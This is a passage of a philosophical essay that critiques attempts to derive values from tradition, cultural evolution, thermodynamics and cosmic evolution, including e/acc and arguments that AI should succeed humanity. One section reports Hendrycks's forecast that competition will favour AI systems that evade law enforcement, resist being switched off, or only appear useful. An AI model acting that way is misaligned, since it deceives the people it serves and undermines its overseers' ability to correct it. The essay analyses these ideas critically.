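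The case is a good argument for deferring to a custom that nobody can explain. The harm is slow and hard to trace, so one cook's experience is weaker evidence than that of many generations. But the argument is only about means, because the women already want to feed their families without poisoning them. If a chemist showed that a quicker method removed the cyanide just as well, they would have no reason to keep the old one, apart from any pleasure or companionship they found in the work.

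Henrich chose manioc because the method works, so the example can't show how often unexplained customs are useful. European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, and usually did them no good. The practice survived partly because most patients recover from most illnesses anyway, and doctors took the credit. A custom's long survival is better evidence that it is useful when people who follow it do noticeably better than those who don't, or when groups that lack it tend to fail.

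### Hayek's third source

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a general case for deferring to inherited rules in a lecture at the London School of Economics in May 1978, which he published as *The Three Sources of Human Values* (1979). He complained that biologists writing about human values recognised only two sources for them, the genes and deliberate thought. Hayek's third source was tradition, by which he meant rules that people learn from one another and that nobody designed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

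1. People follow many rules, such as keeping contracts and respecting property, without knowing everything the rules do for them.
2. Groups came upon these rules largely by accident, and the groups whose rules served them best grew and displaced or absorbed others.
3. The rules that survive therefore reflect a great many trials, in circumstances that no single person has observed.
4. So no one could have designed them, and anyone who replaces them wholesale will probably lose benefits that she didn't know about.

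Hayek had earlier made a similar point about prices. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know about the mine. A rule about property can likewise lead people to act as if they knew why it was useful. He thought such rules often feel harsh because human instincts evolved in small bands, where people shared what they had with their companions.

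The third step is weaker than it looks, because competition between groups tests only the rules that groups have tried, in the conditions of the time, and tests them by whether the group grows. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek denied that the traditions that survive are necessarily good, and remarked that cockroaches have survived for a long time too. He needed another reason to value the traditions he defended, and usually cited the number of people that a market economy can feed.

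The economist Robin Hanson presses this point in *More Fatal Conceits*. Cultural evolution produced markets, but it also produced governments that restrict them, and it seems to be a cause of recent interest in socialism, so one could conclude that socialism is the latest adaptation. Hanson answers that Hayek really relied on economic theory and on the link between capitalism and wealth. Hayek feared that abandoning capitalism would cause death and suffering, and would have thought this bad whatever cultural evolution favoured.

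Hayek also accepted cautious, piecemeal criticism of traditional morality. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Hayek says that new factual knowledge has removed some of the foundations of traditional sexual morality, and that he expects it to change. This fits the evidence reading, on which a rule can stop deserving trust when circumstances change.

### Hanson's argument about drift

Hanson shares Hayek's respect for what cultural evolution achieved in the past, but thinks the process has since broken down. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, Hanson (2026) says that adaptation needs enough variation and selection, in surroundings that don't change too fast. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of which faced frequent wars, pandemics and famines. These cultures have since merged into about a hundred national cultures and then into a few world cultures,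 which are so rich and peaceful that they almost never die. The world economy, which took about a thousand years to double in the peasant era, now doubles about every twenty years.

A simple model shows why these changes matter together. Let *g* be the gap between a society's norms and the most adaptive ones. In each generation, selection closes a fraction *s* of the gap, while drift and changing circumstances widen it by *d*. The gap settles at

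*g* = *d*/*s*

If selection closes half the gap and *d* is 1, the gap settles at 2. If selection weakens until it closes only a tenth, and *d* rises to 3, the gap grows towards 30. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody knows how to measure *g* for a real society. Some drift will also close the gap by luck, though this becomes less likely as norms get closer to the best ones.

Hanson thinks selection still works well on technology and business methods, so not everything has drifted. A firm can try a new machine and go bankrupt if it chose badly. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he argues that the culture of a typical firm gets worse with age, and that industries improve mainly because better firms replace bad ones. But a family can't vary the marriage laws or decide what its neighbours will admire. Only large groups can vary norms like these, and few large groups are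 left, and they seldom fail. He therefore advises people to "change hows but not whys", meaning that they should improve their methods but be conservative about their basic goals.

Hanson uses the word "drift" more broadly than biologists, who use it for chance fluctuations in gene frequencies. On The Jim Rutt Show, he uses it for any cultural change that is neither the result of selection nor a response that earlier selection built into people. A reform that people adopt after decades of argument therefore counts as drift. That is reasonable if the only question is whether the reform is adaptive, but it would be misleading if it suggested that people had made the change for no good reason.

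The psychologist Edison Tan has almost the opposite worry about selection. *The sterile society* (Tan, 2026) argues that modern technology selects too strongly for whatever does best on simple measures of success, which removes the variety that long-term adaptation depends on. Both writers agree that variety is shrinking, and both could be right about selection, since selection among songs for number of plays can be fierce while selection among whole cultures is weak.

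### Falling fertility

Hanson's main evidence of maladaptive drift is that people are having fewer children. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that found global fertility is probably now below replacement for the first time in history, meaning that each generation has too few children to replace itself. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson calls the decline the clearest example of a maladaptive trend, arguing that healthy species don't shrink in times of peace and plenty.

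Economists can explain the decline without drift. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) presents research with Patrick Norrick that attributes the decline to modern life, which makes it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third. On this account, people might want what their great-grandparents wanted but have fewer children because the costs have changed.

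Hanson can accept much of this. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he lists nine ways in which old habits might misfire in new conditions. For example, pensions have replaced children as security in old age, and the pursuit of status now leads people to spend longer in education. He also claims that a healthy process of cultural evolution would correct such mistakes faster. He asked five language models how much faster, and took a middle estimate of about 5.5 times, so that a correction that once took fifty years would now take about 275. This is very weak evidence, because the question is vague, nobody has measured the speed of correction in either period, and the models may have just accepted the question's premise.

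Some groups haven't followed the trend. Hanson says that the Amish in North America and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) double in number about every twenty years. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish would number more than six billion after fourteen doublings, or 280 years. Few trends last that long, and a commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* suggests that the Amish might become more liberal as they grow, with the liberal groups splitting off to form a new majority.

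Hanson also expects innovation to stop as the population falls. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that accepts much of his diagnosis, questions this prediction. It quotes Boyd and Richerson, who think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He does make an exception to his prediction if machines with human-level intelligence arrive in time to replace the missing workers.

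The fertility example also raises the question of what a norm is supposed to be adaptive for. A preference for small families has spread across most of the world in about a century, so it is one of the most successful norms in history if success means being copied, but unsuccessful if success means leaving descendants. This may explain part of the disagreement between Hanson and his colleague Bryan Caplan. A listener to their conversation, which Caplan published as *Hanson-Caplan*, noted that Caplan assumed Western culture is winning because it is better, whereas Hanson expects insular religious cultures to replace it. Many people do adopt Western ways, as Caplan's view would predict, but they tend to have few children afterwards, which supports Hanson's. Hanson can fairly add that a norm that spreads only by copying will eventually run short of people to copy it.

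### Why adaptiveness should matter

*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* raises the question of why maladaptive modern norms would be bad, even if Hanson is right that we have them. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that doesn't reproduce itself, selection between cultures is working normally, so a person who cared only about cultural evolution would have no reason to object. Hanson says he wants people to see their culture from the outside, but the losses he warns about, such as liberal values and several centuries of innovation, are losses only to people who value those things.

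Hanson confirmed in the comments that this is the idea. People value features of their culture that another culture would discard, and the outside view is useful because it shows them the danger of losing those features. If so, it seems he doesn't need to call drift bad in itself. On this answer, the danger matters because of people's own values, and cultural evolution explains why the danger exists.

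Hanson has since come closer to the authority claim. His *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*, from October 2026, argues that experts should give up the common belief in stable moral rules that apply to everyone, as they have given up astrology. "The universe only speaks on morals via evolution," he writes. In his view, evolution selects against people who obey moral rules more than their society rewards them for, and nothing else in the universe compensates them.

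This may be true as a claim about rewards, but a reward isn't a normative reason. For about 150 years England taxed houses by their number of windows, which rewarded people for bricking up windows but didn't make dark rooms better to live in. Hanson would need a premise connecting what evolution rewards to what people ought to value, and he doesn't give one in the post.

A reader comments that the truth of moral realism matters to this kind of analysis. Realists will say that selection can favour people with false moral beliefs, and anti-realists can't treat evolution's results as a standard that holds regardless of what people care about. So neither view makes adaptiveness the standard of right and wrong. A more cautious reading of Hanson's post is that advisers should understand how moral rules actually spread. That is good advice, but it doesn't settle which rules they should try to preserve.

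### A custom that lasted and a custom that ended

Families in China bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years. They folded the toes under and forced the arch to bend, which caused great pain and left many women unable to walk far. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that the custom lasted because a girl with natural feet couldn't marry well. While every other family bound, a family that refused would spare its daughter pain and disability but lose the chance of a good marriage, so it would bind as long as the marriage mattered more to it. If every family stopped together, all their daughters would be spared the harm and nobody's chances of marriage would suffer.

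Reformers ended footbinding by arranging for families to stop together. They founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Ting Hsien, a rural county in northern China, about 99 per cent of the women born before 1890 had bound feet, but hardly any born after 1919 did.

Someone who trusted tradition might have guessed in 1850 that a custom as old as foot-binding must do something useful, and in a sense it did, because it secured marriages. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates have also argued, from interviews with elderly women, that binding kept young girls sitting at handwork such as spinning, which brought in money. On the evidence reading, people can then ask whose purposes the custom served and whether there was a less cruel way to achieve them. On the authority claim, the custom's thousand-year history would still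 count for something after people had answered both questions, and it is hard to see why it should.

Veit (2026), in *Why Socio-Political Beliefs Trump Individual Morality*, points out that a morality that evolved because it promoted cooperation within societies can still lead people to violence. A custom can also help a group to cooperate while harming some of its members, and their suffering may not slow the group's growth. So even if cultural selection generally favours cooperation, as a defender of tradition might say, harmful customs need not be rare failures.

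Slavery lasted even longer than footbinding, and in far more societies. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then used its navy against other countries' slave ships. In 1999 Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. Abolition may still have been adaptive, since Britain prospered and the slaveholding states lost the American Civil War. But if historians found that societies that keep slaves tend to last longer than those that don't, hardly anyone would think this a reason to bring slavery back. People who care about freedom would take it as a reason to strengthen free societies, so that they last as well.

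A defender of the authority claim can argue more weakly that the finding would give people *some* reason to restore slavery, but it is hard to say what that reason would be. If slaveholding societies lasted longer because they grew more food, the food would be worth having, and people could look for another way to grow it. If lasting longer did nobody any good, it isn't clear what would count in favour of it.

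Abolition is also a difficult case for Hanson's advice to leave basic goals alone. A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether people would be better off if their culture had frozen in 1500, and mentions slavery and the Spanish Inquisition. But Europeans built most of the Atlantic slave trade after 1500, so rapid change produced some of the worst slavery in history as well as its abolition. Hanson can reasonably say that people remember the changes they approve of and forget the many that went badly.

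In the same post, Hanson describes people as inheriting their more abstract goals from their culture and reasoning about how to achieve them. Abolitionists reasoned from values that many slaveholders professed, such as that a person shouldn't suffer for no fault of their own, and argued that these values applied to slaves too. It is unclear whether this changed people's goals (the "why") or their means of achieving them (the "how"), so people who followed Hanson's advice could have disagreed about whether to support the abolitionists.

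### Values that don't reproduce themselves

Hanson's best answer to his critics doesn't require evolution to have any authority. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* he says that people who want features such as democracy and gender equality to last far beyond their own lifetimes must combine them with adaptive cultures, because only adaptive cultures last. The argument is:

1. People want some of their values to shape the distant future.
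2. Values shape the distant future only if they belong to a culture that lasts.
3. Only adaptive cultures last.
4. So people have reason to make their values part of an adaptive culture.

The first premise is about what people already want, so the argument supports adaptiveness only as a means to getting it. Someone who cares about the people alive today and has no particular wishes for the year 2500 can reject the argument. But most people care to some extent about what comes after them, and for them it is a serious argument.

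The third premise is almost true by definition if "adaptive" means "able to last", but more doubtful if it means "having many children". The Shakers, an American religious community that forbade sex, depended on converts and on children they took in, and they have shrunk from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful now. But Catholic monks don't have children either, and their orders have lasted some fifteen centuries by recruiting from families that do. A value can survive among people with few descendants as long as others have enough children and some of those children adopt it. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests a similar way to preserve the search for truth through a dark age.

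The argument also limits how much people have reason to give up. Suppose a society could last longer by abandoning equality between men and women. Doing so would not help equality survive, so anyone who wanted the society to last for the sake of equality would have no reason to agree. They might accept a smaller sacrifice, such as spending more on children and less on universities, if it let the society keep the rest of what they value.

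Hanson's proposals leave room for choices like this. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, from October 2026, he says it may be better for people to direct cultural evolution than to bring back blind selection, which in the past worked largely through war, famine and disease. In *Four Culture Fixes* he suggests that investors could bet on how much influence a group will have in a century or two, through its descendants and its culture. The group could then reward its leaders when the estimate rises. Such bets might predict influence quite well, but a cruel regime could also be very influential, so the group would need some other reason to want more influence.

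Hanson admits that very few people have much passion for adaptation as a goal. He therefore offers an alternative in which a group picks an aim it already treats as sacred, such as getting a million people to live in space, and rewards its leaders when investors expect the aim to be achieved sooner. A declining civilisation would take longer to achieve it, so the group would have a reason to prevent the decline. That reason would come from what its members want for the future, and a group with a different aim could use the same method.

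## The universe's physical tendencies and the claims of our successors

Some writers think that the universe already has a direction and that people should adopt it as their aim. A group that wants a million people to live in space, by contrast, has chosen its own aim. The appeal to the universe's direction is the broadest form of the argument from nature. Its direction claim covers all matter, from molecules to companies, and its authority claim is that people should side with whatever futures physics makes likely, including futures in which other beings have replaced them.

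### The accelerationist argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, above all artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* sets out its case from physics. The essay appeared in the newsletter of "Beff Jezos", a pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

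1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, a process in which matter rearranges itself so that it draws energy from its surroundings and preserves and copies its own form.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
3. More copies capture more energy, so this explains why living things replicate and evolve. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale.
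4. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism directs resources to those that are useful to civilisation, so it is a form of intelligence too.
5. Central control reduces variety, which makes a civilisation less able to adapt.
6. So people should help the process to accelerate, and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

The essay has no particular loyalty to biological life. It expects that consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars.

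The fourth and fifth steps are claims about economics, and someone could defend them as Hayek did, without mentioning physics. For the fifth, the essay cites Fisher's theorem, which doesn't imply that a population's average fitness will rise. The distinctive steps are the second, which is a claim about physics, and the sixth, which is advice.

### What England's bound says

The essay credits its physics to Jeremy England, who published *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013) while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His starting point is that the laws governing single particles work equally well in both directions. A film of two molecules colliding looks just as plausible when someone plays it backwards. A film of a burning log does not, because the heat spreads into the surroundings and almost never gathers again. For a system in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature,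 physicists can state the difference exactly:

probability of a path ÷ probability of the reverse path = exp(*Q*/*kT*)

Here *Q* is the heat released along the path, *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to run backwards.

England applied this to things that copy themselves. Let *g* be the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and *δ* the rate at which each turns back into its raw materials. The entropy produced when one replicator becomes two, Δ*s*, in units of *k*, must then satisfy

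Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

So anything that copies itself quickly and seldom falls apart must produce at least a certain amount of entropy, much of it usually by releasing heat. In a 2012 preprint of the paper, England applied this to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years, or about 35,000 hours. The natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5, which he converts into a minimum of 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The copying reaction gives off about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that its minimum would be 16, more than the reaction gives off, so DNA could not copy itself that fast on the same fuel.

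This is the minimum heat a replicator must release. It doesn't follow that replicators that release more are more likely to exist, just as the minimum fuel for a flight to New York doesn't show that airlines try to burn fuel. According to MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow*, England calculated that a dividing *E. coli* cell has to release only a little more than a sixth of the heat it actually releases. Bacteria could therefore grow much faster without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, and biologists need some other explanation of why they don't.

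The bound may say even less than this. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, keeps England's framework but extends the formula to a population of *n* replicators, where it becomes

*σ* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*) + ln *n*

with *σ* standing for the entropy produced in making one more replicator, apart from the effect of crowding. The right-hand side grows without limit as the population grows, but *σ* is a finite number. Kolchinsky concludes that nothing can both copy itself at a fixed rate per individual and turn back into its raw materials at a fixed rate per individual.

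Real replicators usually decay in a different way, by breaking down into waste. Kolchinsky points out that this is a separate process, so its speed has no general connection with the entropy that copying produces. If *δ* is set to the death rate of bacteria, about 0.0005 per generation, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy, whereas England estimated that a dividing bacterium produces about 330 billion. Because the minimum is more than 40 billion times lower than England's estimate, biologists can learn almost nothing about bacteria from it.

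### From England to "exponentially favors"

England also proposed a more speculative idea, called dissipative adaptation. Suppose light or shaking keeps pushing a collection of molecules around. To change shape, the molecules often have to absorb enough energy to get over a barrier. If they then lose that energy as heat, they can't easily change back. Changes that involve a lot of absorption and loss therefore tend to last, and after a while the collection may look well suited to its source of energy.

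In 2017, Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* reported the first tests of the idea. In one, computer-simulated mixtures of chemicals ended up surprisingly often in rare states that were finely matched to the available energy. This is evidence about how order can arise, but simulated chemicals are very different from civilisations. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes England as admitting in 2015 that his theory should seem "too simple an idea to be true", and that the reality is more complicated.

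The accelerationists' second step goes far beyond this. The exponential in the physics compares a process with its own reverse, but the essay treats it as a comparison between two futures. A log is overwhelmingly more likely to burn to ash than ash is to turn back into a log. Yet a log in a shed may lie there for years, even though burning it would produce more entropy. Comparing two futures also requires knowing how easily each could come about. England himself offered his idea about energy absorption as a hypothesis to test in particular systems.

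It is also unclear whether judging things by how much entropy they produce would favour civilisations. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. A defender of this standard might measure power per kilogram instead, since a human body gives off thousands of times more heat per kilogram than the Sun. But a burning match gives off more heat per kilogram than either. Someone who values a city more than a star or a match therefore has a reason other than entropy.

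Even the idea that physics favours replicators depends on a human classification. England imagines showing every possible arrangement of a system's particles to a microbiologist, who says how many healthy bacteria each one contains. The description of the particles doesn't specify which arrangements count as bacteria, and people could sort the same arrangements in many other ways. The microbiologist's classification is useful and tracks real patterns, but someone has to be interested in bacteria to choose it.

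### From what is likely to what is worth wanting

Even if physical law makes larger and smarter civilisations likely, it does not follow that people have a duty to bring them about. Saying that the universe "favours" such civilisations would mean only that it makes them probable. Scientific American reported England's theory as implying that the origin and evolution of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill", and nobody thinks that people have a duty to help rocks roll downhill.

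The advice to help the universe is also puzzling. If larger civilisations will arise whatever people do, they don't need help. If they will arise only with people's help, both outcomes are physically possible and people have to decide which one they want. An accelerationist can reply that an outcome may be likely *because* people will work for it, as a harvest is likely because farmers will sow. This is a fair answer to the objection that effort would be pointless. But farmers sow because they want to eat, and the likelihood of a harvest only means that their work will probably succeed.

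A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* asked what we would think of a doctor who refused to treat a woman's cancer because her death was the will of the universe and her body would nourish younger living things. Others raised similar cases, and a sympathetic reader answered that the idea is not to let everything happen. Life is the thing worth expanding, this reader argued, so whatever helps it expand is good and a virus that wipes out humanity is bad. That position is more sensible, but it no longer relies on the universe's supposed will. Physics produces both viruses and doctors, and this reader sides with the doctors because of a judgment that physics doesn't supply.

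The essay says that people needn't worry about "zombie" intelligences, which think without experiencing anything, because they would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. It gives no evidence for this, and experience might equally use energy without bringing any advantage. More importantly, the reassurance makes sense only to someone who thinks that a universe full of zombies would be a loss. If capturing energy were what mattered, zombies that captured it efficiently would be as good as conscious intelligences that did. Most people will agree that consciousness matters, but that gives them a standard for judging what physics produces, and they could use it to reject a future that physics made likely.

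Verdon later made a more practical case in a December 2023 interview with Lex Fridman. He suggested judging a civilisation's progress by how much energy it can use, and argued that happiness makes a poor target because people can find shortcuts to it, such as drugs. Energy use is easier to measure than happiness, and it can be a useful sign of progress, since poor countries that use more energy often become healthier and richer. But a country could also raise its energy use by heating empty buildings, and recognising that as a shortcut requires some idea of what the energy is for.

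### A cosmological ethics

The philosopher Clément Vidal tries more carefully to draw values from physics and evolution in *The Beginning and the End* (2013). He says he is taking inspiration from science, not deducing moral theorems from it. He concludes that the ultimate good is the infinite continuation of the evolutionary process.

Vidal begins with thermodynamics. In 1912 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald told people to treasure free energy rather than waste it. Robert Freitas proposed in 1979 that all living beings should act to minimise the total entropy of the universe. Accelerationists praise the conversion of free energy into entropy, so people have drawn opposite ethical conclusions from the same physics. In practice they partly agree, since Vidal and many accelerationists both want civilisation to capture more of the sunlight that now disappears into space. But Vidal wants it for "intelligent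 work", which the second law of thermodynamics doesn't distinguish from any other kind.

Explaining familiar wrongs by thermodynamics also gives strange results. Vidal says that killing is clearly bad because it destroys an organisation of a trillion cells. If that were the reason, killing a blue whale would be thousands of times worse than killing a child. He also reports Freitas's principle that beings with more order have greater rights, and the same comparison would apply to it.

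Vidal answers the objection about "is" and "ought" by comparing Spencer's attack on poor relief with the argument that we should promote biodiversity because humans need it. He thinks both commit the naturalistic fallacy, yet hardly anyone objects to the biodiversity argument, so he concludes that we should ask how to commit the fallacy rather than whether to. But people accept the biodiversity argument because its unstated premise, that we should protect what people need, is far more credible than Spencer's premise that we should treat the weak as nature does.

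Vidal also calls fitness "tautologically a good value, because it implies survival". He defines it as the number of agents in the future divided by the number now. By this definition, a drug-resistant infection that spreads from ten patients to thirty has high fitness. Even if fitness implies survival by definition, it doesn't follow that the survival is good.

Vidal partly recognises this. He says that evolutionary values help creatures adapt for any purpose, so they are better at supplying means than ends. He therefore adds what he calls developmental values, including moral growth in individuals and less violence in societies. These are good aims, but they can conflict with his ultimate good, the infinite continuation of evolution. By that standard, a universe where microbes evolve forever on a million planets has a better future than one where a peaceful civilisation lasts ten billion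 years and then ends. Someone who prefers the civilisation cares more about what evolution produces and how those products live than about whether the process continues.

### What our descendants may want

Other writers predict where evolution leads without treating the destination as good. Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, argues that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply want to have more descendants, and will know that they want this. Humans don't yet have such a goal, only a mess of evolved habits and desires. Hanson thinks that in varied and changing surroundings, a creature with the explicit goal would be better at working out how to achieve it, so selection would favour such creatures, whether "biological or artificial".

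He thinks the prediction holds in almost any kind of society. If mobs punish people who break their rules, selection will favour those who please the mobs. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who win its approval. In each case, pleasing those in power would be a way to have more descendants.

Hanson's prediction is plausible about behaviour but less secure about ultimate goals. Suppose a machine can copy its goals exactly and wants its descendants to build cathedrals a million years from now. For most of that time it has good reason to gather resources and copy itself, just as a machine that valued only descendants would. Selection can't favour one over the other while they behave alike. It can once the first machine starts building, because spending resources on cathedrals leaves fewer for copies. The prediction is therefore strongest if competition never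 eases.

Hanson calls the prospect disturbing. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. Even that would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens, and the civilisation might slowly rot in the meantime. He decides that the escape isn't worth these drawbacks. In a later note he concedes that having the most descendants might, in some conditions, also serve other values, though such conditions could be hard to maintain.

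In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes a similar forecast about AI. He thinks natural selection can act on AI systems too, since companies modify existing systems and copy the most successful ones. He expects competition to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread themselves at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, a company that tells its system not to get caught breaking the law may beat one that tells its system not to break it. A system that is troublesome to switch off is also likely to last longer than one that is easy to replace.

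But people do some of the selecting, and they may select for other qualities, as dog breeders did for gentleness. Hendrycks answers that customers can select only for what they can see, so a system that merely appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful. How far his forecast holds depends on how well people can inspect these systems and whether they can agree on rules for them.

Hanson and Hendrycks both expect competition to fill the future with agents that are good at spreading themselves, though Hanson predicts an explicit goal and Hendrycks mainly predicts behaviour. Hanson would accept this future because he thinks a stagnant civilisation under a single government would be worse, but Hendrycks wants to prevent it because he cares about what happens to people. He also thinks it would be bad for the AIs, which could be locked in endless conflict and might suffer. Neither verdict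 follows from the forecast, since someone who thought fitness had authority over our values could believe all of Hendrycks's predictions and welcome them.

Some of the disagreement is about the available remedies. Hendrycks proposes better training incentives, checks inside the systems and regulation, none of which requires stopping evolution altogether. He also questions the case for haste, even for someone who wants intelligence to fill the universe. Slowing down would lose at most a few galaxies a year, which is very little compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

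### Arguments for siding with successors

Some people go further and think that AI systems ought to take humanity's place, often appealing to nature. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Hendrycks quotes, reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page regarded digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber says that humans won't remain the crown of creation, and finds greatness in belonging to a scheme that is "leading the universe from lower complexity towards higher complexity". Both statements combine a prediction with a value judgment. If the next step were natural but involved torturing every conscious being, Page would presumably not call it desirable. Greater complexity isn't always better either, since a torture chamber can be very complex.

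Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, gave a more explicit argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

1. Nobody controls the world or speaks for the whole of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession by AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. The first of his four steps is the easiest to doubt, because governments have agreed to restrict some dangerous technologies without a world government. Even if all four are true, they show only what will happen. His separate reason for welcoming succession is that he sees the change from beings that replicate to beings that others design as a great stage in the history of the universe. He says people can choose to regard the new beings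 as offspring and take pride in them.

Comparing artificial successors to offspring gives people a reason to hope that those successors do well. But parents' pride usually depends on what their children do, and few parents would be proud of a child who killed the rest of the family. Whether people should be proud of artificial successors would likewise depend on what the successors were like and how they came to power.

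The accelerationists also argue in their essay that human civilisation would never have existed if every species in our past had feared the species that might branch off from it. We are glad it exists because human lives contain love, knowledge and much else that we value. The example therefore supports letting new kinds of being arise if their lives will contain something of value, but not otherwise. A new species can also branch off without the old one dying out.

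Appeals to the successors' own worth avoid these problems. In a 2017 article, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that people have strong reason to give future generations a much better world if they would have to sacrifice comparatively little. He thinks that if artificial beings could have much better lives than humans, people should eventually let humanity die out so that the Earth's resources can support those beings instead. Daniel Faggella, who held a gathering on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer it to determine the future. Consciousness is one of the qualities he looks for.

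These arguments don't need the authority claim. If a certain kind of machine would have a wonderful life, that is a reason to create it even if every physical tendency is against it. If it would feel nothing, being the next step in cosmic evolution wouldn't make up for that. These are the right kind of arguments for succession, but they have serious difficulties. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so people could give up their place to beings that experience nothing. Many philosophers also think it matters more to protect existing people and what they care about than to create more happy beings. A happy machine that is never created isn't made worse off, because it never exists.

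The case for creating such beings is also stronger than the case for making way for them. Suppose a unit of resources produces one unit of well-being when humans use it and ten when these beings do. If they had all of a hundred units of resources, they would produce a thousand units of well-being. If humans kept one unit, the total would be 991. A person who cares only about the total must still prefer the first arrangement, but anyone who gives even slight weight to humanity's survival can choose the second and lose less than one per cent of the well-being.

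Our successors would probably be glad to have replaced us, whatever their values. Machines that love music and machines that care only about making copies of themselves would each endorse the history that led to them, so people can't use their approval to decide which to build. If people create conscious machines, those machines will have interests, and it would be wrong to treat them cruelly. They could have a claim to protection and a share of resources, but it wouldn't follow that humans should adopt their values or leave them the world.

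## How unusual human values are, and what follows

People have more reason to expect their successors to share their values if those values are common among intelligent beings. If most intelligent beings ended up kind and fair, it would matter less who came after us. Nobody has met another intelligent species, so the evidence comes from other animals and from the range of human societies. The animal evidence is indirect, because biologists have to infer what animals care about from what they do.

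### Killing among mammals

Males kill infants in many mammal species besides lions. Lukas and Huchard (2014), in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, gathered field records on 260 species and found the behaviour in 119 of them. They counted a species only if observers in the wild had clearly identified the killer as an adult male. They classed a species as having no male infanticide only if observers had watched mothers and young for more than three breeding seasons without seeing an infanticide.

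Infanticide by males occurs in 76 per cent of the species whose females do not breed on a yearly cycle, but in only 28 per cent of those whose females do. A male lion that kills cubs can mate with their mother sooner, but this advantage mostly disappears in species where the mother won't mate until next year anyway. Infanticide is also more common where a few males father most of the young and soon lose their position to rivals. Some lineages seem to have lost it after females began mating with many males, which makes it hard for a male to tell which infants are his.

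Biologists have studied some kinds of mammal much more closely than others, so these figures don't mean that almost half of all mammal species kill infants. GMA News reported that Huchard's estimate for mammals in general was about 25 per cent. According to *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog*, Lukas and Huchard later found records of females killing infants in 89 of 289 species.

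In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (2016), Gómez, Verdú and colleagues measured how often mammals kill members of their own species for any reason. They compiled causes of death for 1,024 species and found such killings in almost 40 per cent of them. On average, the killings accounted for about 0.3 per cent of deaths. Related species tend to have similar rates, so Gómez and colleagues used our place in the mammal family tree to predict a rate for humans. They predicted 2 per cent, nearly seven times the average.

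They then compared this prediction with records from more than 600 human populations. The level of violence in prehistoric bands and tribes was close to the prediction. Most historical periods before the modern age were more violent than predicted, and societies with a state have been less violent. The figures vary widely within each period, and many fatal wounds leave no mark on a skeleton, so the trend is more reliable than any single number.

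Humans are therefore not unusually gentle mammals by descent, though they aren't the most violent either. *The evolutionary level of human violence* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) reports from the same data that more than 19 per cent of meerkat deaths are caused by other meerkats. Meerkats also babysit one another's pups, so a species can be both very cooperative and very violent. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) compared 100 primate species and found that mild and lethal aggression have evolved largely separately, so quarrelling within a species is not a reliable sign of killing.

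A low rate of killing isn't evidence of kindness. Gómez and colleagues found less lethal violence in solitary species and in those that don't defend territories, but these species may have fewer occasions to fight.

### Whether chimpanzees help one another

Experiments can give better evidence of an animal's motives. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. A person the chimpanzees barely knew reached through the bars for a stick that was too far away. They often handed it over, whether or not they got a reward, and so did 18-month-old children in a similar test. *With a Little Help from a Friend*, a commentary on the study, adds that the chimpanzees kept helping when it took more effort. In another experiment, they helped an unrelated chimpanzee reach food.

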